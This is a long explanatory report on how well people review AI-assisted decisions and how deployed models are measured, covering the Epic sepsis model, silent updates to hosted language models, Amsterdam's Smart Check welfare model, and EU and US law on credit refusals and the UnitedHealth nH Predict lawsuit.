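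Following correct advice matters as much as catching errors. Suppose Larkfield's model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and its officers behave like the participants who saw no explanations. They would correct 20 errors but also overrule about 286 correct recommendations. At those rates, review reduces total errors only if the model is wrong in more than 43% of cases. Officers would probably overrule a reliable model less often than the participants did. Still, simply telling staff to be more sceptical could add more errors than it corrects.

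In some experiments, explanations helped people review AI answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. With explanations from a language model, people recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit. When the first diagnosis on the list and its explanation were both wrong,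 the radiologists adopted that diagnosis 80% of the time.

It is less clear whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the basic output. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%, so better advice may account for part of the radiologists' gain. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for correctness, but there was no significant effect in cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format.

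*Trusting the Tool* cites research that could reconcile these results. It found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader can check each step of a logical argument, but can check little in a plausible story about why a stranger probably earns a high income. If Larkfield's model refuses someone because of a low recorded income, the officer can compare that figure with a payslip. If an explanation attributes 40% of a refusal to card debt, the officer has no similar way to check whether that weight is right.

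### Changes in design and workload

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. For example, a loan officer would record a provisional decision based on the file, then open the score and explain any change to the decision. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for borderline or high-stakes cases than for every application.

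Correcting the machine should also take no more effort than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so required extra work. If Larkfield's officers can accept a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, the form encourages them to accept it.

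The evidence for training reviewers is weaker. Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they chose candidates. Their choices shifted by about 13% away from common stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on how decisions turned out, but the experiment didn't test whether either would help. Changing the model so that it no longer used gender or nationality did reduce gender bias in that experiment.

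### From experiments to ordinary work

When researchers assign people at random to different advice and the groups then decide differently, the advice caused the difference. It is harder to say how large the effect would be in an office. Participants usually work for minutes or hours, with no backlog, no manager's targets and no applicant who might complain. They also don't risk being blamed for a bad loan after overruling the machine. The Washington experiment did impose a four-minute limit, but every participant had the same limit, so the effect of time pressure can't be measured from it.

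Professional experience may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers or tasks that didn't match the participants' jobs, while the other four all involved experts doing familiar tasks. The mammogram experiment doesn't fit this pattern, though it was designed to give wrong suggestions unusually often.

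*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This suggests that the physicians with the chatbot weren't simply copying its assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have caught its mistakes.

Recruiters in ordinary work can also improve on an AI's suggestions. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search CVs with names, photos and gender hidden. If recruiters had contacted only the AI's top candidates, women in the database would have been contacted at 70% of the rate for men. The figure was 81% when recruiters ignored the AI's list and 85% when they checked it and then searched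 for themselves. However, recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill, so differences between jobs could explain some of the improvement. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

A better model may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues with a higher-quality one. The suggested reason is that people stop paying attention when a system is usually right. Larkfield could test this by occasionally adding fictitious files with known errors to its officers' normal queue, along with files that the model scored correctly. It would then know how many errors its officers catch and how many good decisions they overturn.

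## Measurements of systems in use

Experiments with prepared cases don't show how a system performs in everyday use, so researchers compare its outputs with what later happened to real patients or applicants. Hospitals are a good place to start because they store a model's scores with the records of each patient's treatment.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that rates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the rating passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

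Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had given most of the flagged patients with sepsis timely antibiotics. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely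 antibiotics, roughly one for every 38 patients it flagged.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from the definition of sepsis. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, a health policy institute, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients doctors are already treating. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value.

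So this was not data drift. The model may have performed just as poorly in its first week at Michigan, and nobody outside Epic had published an evaluation of it. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original. Andrew Wong, who had led the Michigan study, also led the first large outside test of the new version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital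 visits in four health systems after each had switched to it. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerted patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases without a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
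| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But one hospital can't simply use another's threshold. At Michigan, the threshold had to be as low as 14 to catch 60% of cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer.

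The model is unreliable in the first hour after a patient arrives until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases rather than 60%.

Staff would also still see many false alarms. They would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make any single alert more accurate.

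All of these figures depend on what doctors did. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so cases that nobody treated are missing. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level after the switch, which suggests that the new model didn't inflate them much. However, all four health systems had used alerts from the old model, so the earlier level doesn't show what the rate would be without alerts.

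### Moving a model and keeping it for years

The differences between these four health systems show how the model's results vary by place, but not whether the model gets worse with age at any one of them. A hospital needs to test an imported model before the first alert, and to repeat the same test at intervals on any model it keeps for years.

All four systems had trained the Epic model on local data first, so the study can't show what happens when a hospital skips that step. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) studied that question using records of 216,536 intensive-care stays from a Swiss hospital, a US hospital and a group of US hospitals. Models trained on one source and applied unchanged to another had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.69, while models trained on all the available local data reached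 0.70 to 0.77.

Some differences between collections may have had nothing to do with the patients. One type of immature white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others. The researchers suspect that laboratories reported it differently. A model would treat such a difference as a change in the patient's blood.

Tranchellini and colleagues compared five ways to set up a model at a new hospital:

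- use the imported model unchanged
- continue its training on local patients, either lightly (fine-tuning) or more fully (retraining)
- train a new model on local patients alone
- pool the old and new patients and train on both
- train on both while forcing the model to represent the two groups of patients in a similar way, a method called domain adaptation

The best choice depended on how much local data the hospital had. With up to about 8,000 stays, retraining the imported model worked best, followed by pooling. Between 8,000 and 32,000 stays, domain adaptation worked best. Above 32,000, a hospital could do well with pooled data or with its own data alone. Fine-tuning, the usual method in earlier research, consistently did worse than the best alternatives.

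A small hospital may do better with an imported model than with one trained on its own limited data. One type of model had an AUC of 0.57 when trained locally on 5% of the Swiss data, and 0.69 when imported unchanged from the group of US hospitals. All of these results come from historical records, and no hospital treated patients with the models, so they are estimates of what would happen in use. They also cover wealthy hospitals with unusually complete data.

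To measure change over time, researchers have to keep the hospital, the model and the definition of the outcome the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) came close to this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. The researchers ran the new Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits but hid the scores from staff, so alerts couldn't influence treatment. They calculated the model's accuracy for every week from mid-March to the end of August 2024 and detected no drift.

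That is reassuring about those months, but the model was trained on data from patients seen between January and May 2023. The weekly comparison began in March 2024, and accuracy could already have fallen by then. Six months is also short compared with the decade over which a model's accuracy declined in the US veterans' hospitals that Davis and colleagues studied.

Dutta and colleagues also show that a change in the definition of sepsis could easily be mistaken for drift. They applied three official definitions to the same visits. One produced 5,832 cases and another 2,366, and the model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. If a hospital switched definitions between two annual checks, its model's AUC could rise or fall without any change in the model or the patients. For the same reason, the original Epic model's AUCs of 0.63 at Michigan in 2019 and 0.65 to 0.84 in the later study don't show that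 the model improved over time.

The result also depended on timing. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first such order, the AUC under the most common research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Part of the model's apparent performance may therefore have come from patients doctors were already worried about.

Few hospitals have even six months of such measurements. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) reports that most clinical AI tools in use never undergo systematic re-evaluation, and that monitoring rarely has a budget. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, asked the public for evidence on practical ways to detect and manage drift in AI devices. The request imposed no new duties, but it shows that the regulator was still looking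 for methods years after hospitals had begun to rely on such models.

### Hosted language models

A company that builds on a hosted language model may miss an unannounced update. *Test Before You Deploy* cites a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same programming tasks. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall occurred because the June version tended to put formatting marks around its code that display well in a chat window but stop the code from running. The figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, but the change would still have broken a product that ran the answers automatically.

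A system's behaviour can also change when nobody intends an update. *Test Before You Deploy* recounts three faults in Anthropic's systems in August 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, and another inserted stray foreign characters into answers. Customers were still requesting the same model by the same name. Anthropic published an account afterwards, but at the time deployers could detect the faults only by noticing bad answers.

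Nobody outside the providers can count how many changes go unannounced, because an outsider sees only the announced ones and those that happen to show up in a test. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, measured disclosure instead. They examined the public documents and interfaces of nine model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and scored each on 29 questions. Some of the results were:

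| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that deployers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Marks which changes affect safety | 2 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model in use is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |

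Providers announce launches and prices far more reliably than they describe changes to models already in use. The model name in a deployer's software may also refer to a succession of models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. It listed those releases publicly, but a deployer who relied on the name alone would have missed all of them.

The same gap makes published safety tests hard to use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't specify which of the dated versions offered to developers produced them. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap by naming the fixed version it tested, though some of its figures came from other internal versions.

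A model can also behave differently when the customer buys it from a company other than its developer. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, so a model can refuse a request on Azure that it answers when bought directly from OpenAI. Companies that host models can also store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used.

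Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, another host, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. If the contents change, so does the code, which makes an unannounced swap easy to spot. Customers can also still call the older versions.

One researcher did all the scoring, and a second checked the evidence for each score. A more important limitation is that the scores describe only documents. A provider with excellent release notes may still make changes it doesn't list, and one with poor notes may have changed nothing. The study shows how little deployers can find out about changes, but it doesn't measure how often silent updates harm them.

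Deployers can do much of the testing themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that they write down what an application must do, group the tests by type of risk, and review any update that misses a threshold before adopting it. For a programming assistant, the thresholds might be a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting of structured data, and no security violations. The study compared Claude models on 25 prompts. Login and database functions stayed stable but structured data often broke, a difference that an average over all the tasks could have hidden.

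Deployers can review an update before adopting it only if they can postpone it. When a provider changes a model under the same name, the new behaviour reaches customers at once. Larkfield would also need to run its tests on a schedule, perhaps every night, and have a fallback, such as passing fee questions to staff.

The number of tests also matters. Suppose Larkfield requires its assistant to pass at least 95% of 20 test requests, and an update lowers its true pass rate to 90%. The assistant would still pass the check about 39% of the time by luck. With 200 requests, it would pass less than 1% of the time. *Test Before You Deploy* sets its own thresholds by intuition and names the lack of a better method as an open problem.

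Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' contracts restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader bans on using the service to compete with the provider. A lender should make sure that its contract allows it to test its own assistant, even though a lender doing so is hardly competing with OpenAI.

### When cost stands in for medical need

Measurements of accuracy assume that the model predicts the right thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this was not true of an algorithm US health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

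That is true on average, but Abdelqader and colleagues explain that Black patients had historically cost less than white patients with the same level of illness, largely because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

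Two women with the same diabetes and heart disease might have different medical costs. One sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $6,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first woman higher, although the second may need help more. Better data or a more powerful model would only reproduce that ranking more exactly, and testing the scores against costs wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers found it because they could compare the scores with the patients' actual health.

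The fix in such a case is to choose another target, and that decision belongs to whoever defines the programme's purpose. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness because it learned to predict billing codes and doctors' actions instead of the illness itself. A welfare office that trains a model on its staff's past judgements runs the same risk.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker who notices something odd in a welfare application can send it to the city's investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. This may delay the applicant's payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias than in the existing process.

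Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its documentation. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center. The team left out gender, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating.

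The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. City staff had decided which of those cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective, so the model could learn their biases. Staff had also labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation-worthy", whereas the ordinary process flagged only about 7% of people.

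Before the model affected any applicant, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. Officials judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model failed this test, wrongly flagging 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

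Measuring only how reliable the flags were would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the model treated Dutch applicants worse. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6% had nothing worth investigating, compared with 33.3% of the other flagged applicants.

The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

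To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. On the earlier applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often. It also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained. Parents had already been wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, and that gap widened.

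The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had advised the city in March 2022 to abandon the project regardless of the test results. It considered profiling every applicant disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs, such as age, and continued.

In spring and summer 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications. The direction of bias changed again:

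| Screening | Groups with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| Original model on earlier applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model on earlier applications | Men; nationalities about equal |
| Corrected model in the live pilot | Women, Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding cases that deserved one.

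Label shift can explain the excess of flags. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications truly deserved investigation, the odds calculation for label shift gives an application with a score of 0.56 a real chance of about 9% of deserving it. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about one time in 13 even if the model treated both sexes alike. The staff who judged the flags may also have influenced the result, since the pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers' own and a flag counted as wrongful only if an employee decided it was. No one has tested either explanation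 on the individual records, which the city still holds.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This contradicts the journalists' finding on performance. The journalists used totals that the city had calculated for them, but the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, so both accounts remain somewhat uncertain.

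The sources also disagree about whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article reports that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register may explain the difference. It describes an employee checking each application that the model had flagged. That employee already knew the model's verdict, so the check was not an independent decision on the application.

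In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project team had wanted about another year of testing. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The decision spared applicants from a model that nobody could show to be fair. But it also returned them to caseworkers whose errors the city had measured and not corrected, a criticism that Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made afterwards. The public register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes a claim from before the pilot that it treats groups more equally than the existing process.

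### Access, missing outcomes and comparison groups

Observing a system in use can reveal failures that a test on old data would miss, as the reversal in Amsterdam shows. But it depends on the people who control the data. European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the organization knows of. The arrangement protects applicants' privacy, but outsiders have to trust that the officials ran the right test on the right data, and they can't check individual files when a result looks odd.

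Even full access doesn't reveal outcomes that nobody recorded. Amsterdam knew little about mistakes in applications that hadn't looked suspicious, just as a lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would again provide the missing data, but it would subject some people to an intrusive check solely for measurement, which is a serious objection when the check includes a home visit. Reviewing only the paperwork would find fewer errors but might be easier to justify.

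Measuring a model's accuracy also doesn't establish whether it helps patients. Wong and colleagues measured how well the new Epic model identified sepsis, but not whether it reduced deaths. If deaths fell after a hospital introduced the model, the cause might be new staff, a milder flu season or a change in who came to the hospital. A silent run like the one at Mass General Brigham measures accuracy more cleanly because alerts don't influence treatment, but for the same reason it can't show whether alerts help.

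To measure the effect of warnings, a hospital needs a comparison group from the same time and place. Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in an emergency department, in which warnings to doctors and pharmacists led to faster antibiotics. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned each application to the model or a caseworker, then had the same investigators judge the results without knowing which had flagged the file. Even with 800 applications on each side, small differences between groups would have been hard to confirm, so the pilot would have needed to run longer or include other cities.

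## Court and regulator records on unexplained refusals and unequal treatment

Amsterdam let journalists test its model, but few organisations do so voluntarily. Courts and regulators can force an organisation to give reasons or hand over documents if a law entitles somebody to them. How much a refused applicant can find out therefore depends heavily on where they live and what they applied for.

### Explanations under European law

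In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by a rating company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide it.

A second court, in Vienna, had to enforce that ruling but didn't know exactly what the company owed the customer. In February 2022 it referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

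According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could do this by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people.

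The words "actually applied" require an explanation that accurately describes how the decision was made. The Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but did not require it, so two companies could both follow the judgment and give the same customer different reasons.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to keep information secret must now give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access and decides what, if anything, the customer may see.

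The judgment also settles who has to explain. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without that ruling, the phone operator could have said it didn't know how the score was calculated, and the rating company could have said it hadn't refused anyone.

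Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output even if a human makes them, so a signature from one of Larkfield's loan officers would not remove the right.

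It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that date. The amending law postponed the obligations for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III.

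Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, so it seems to have formally applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems and require providers to give deployers the information they need for an explanation. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before 2 December 2027 could be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so the article will probably have little practical effect until then.

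### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Under Regulation B, it is expressly insufficient to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Larkfield's letter gives only a score, so it would break this rule.

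Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must be factors it actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender can choose its method of selecting reasons and need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The European judgment requires more, since the customer must be able to understand how the company used the data.

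The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it wrote that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that lenders can't simply tick the closest reason on the agency's sample form. For instance, "purchasing history" is probably too vague if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop.

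On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced compliance burdens. The circulars had set out how the Bureau read the law and what it was likely to enforce, but had never created duties of their own.

The Act, Regulation B's notice rules and the commentary all remain binding or in use, and none of them exempts a model because it is complex. Applicants can also still sue. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone therefore still takes a legal risk. But the federal regulator is less likely to contact the lender about it, and applicants have lost the clearest official statement of what they can demand.

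### Disparate impact and Regulation B

A notice gives one applicant the lender's reasons for refusing them, but it can't show that the lender refuses one group more often than another. US law has two ways to address such a disparity. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

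A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. Suppose a US lender refuses everyone with less than three years of credit history, and the rule excludes 40% of applicants born abroad and 10% of the rest. The applicants must first show that the rule causes the difference. The lender can then defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicants can still win if they identify another practice that meets the need with less effect on the group, perhaps counting a record of rent payments. The last step is especially important for AI models because a lender can often choose among models that are about equally accurate.

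Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026. The Bureau argued mainly that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws partly because those laws refer to how a practice affects people. The Bureau also followed an April 2025 order in which the president opposed disparate-impact liability, arguing that it pushes businesses to take race into account to avoid statistical gaps.

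Critics, including consumer and fair-housing groups, reply that Congress meant the Act to cover disparate impact. Committee reports on the Act's 1976 extension referred to the Supreme Court's leading case on disparate impact in employment, and Regulation B had reflected that reading for almost half a century. The critics also argue that a rule against only intentional discrimination can't reach an algorithm that learned a harmful pattern from old loans without anybody intending it.

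The Bureau's textual argument is serious, but the critics are right about the practical effect, because most of the disparities that researchers find in models are unintended. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, and some state laws allow them more widely. Courts could also decide that the Bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. Until a court does, a lender that never tests its car loans or credit cards for group differences faces less federal legal risk than it did before July.

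### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

When no law gives a refused person a useful explanation, a lawsuit may reveal the reasons. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action on behalf of people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans.

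The case concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will need care and when they should leave. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to decide when to stop paying, and pressed staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length. That would leave less than five hours of leeway if applied to a single 20-day stay, but far more if applied to the average over many patients.

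UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. Cases they can't approve go to about 122 medical directors, physicians who, according to the company, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict.

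If that is accurate, a doctor made every refusal. But UnitedHealth also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still qualifies. An early predicted discharge could therefore lead to an early review, and each review is another occasion for a refusal. In this way, the tool could influence how many patients lose coverage even if no medical director ever saw its output. Determining whether it did would require the company's records of how it organised its work.

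In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will not decide whether nH Predict is accurate.

Even this narrow question has opened many of the company's files. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March settled what UnitedHealth has to give the plaintiffs:

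| Must produce | Need not produce |
|---|---|
| Policies and staff training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Analyses of whether nH Predict meets accepted medical standards, as a separate category |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Projected savings on care after a hospital stay | The companies' general revenue and profits |
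| Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors involved | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
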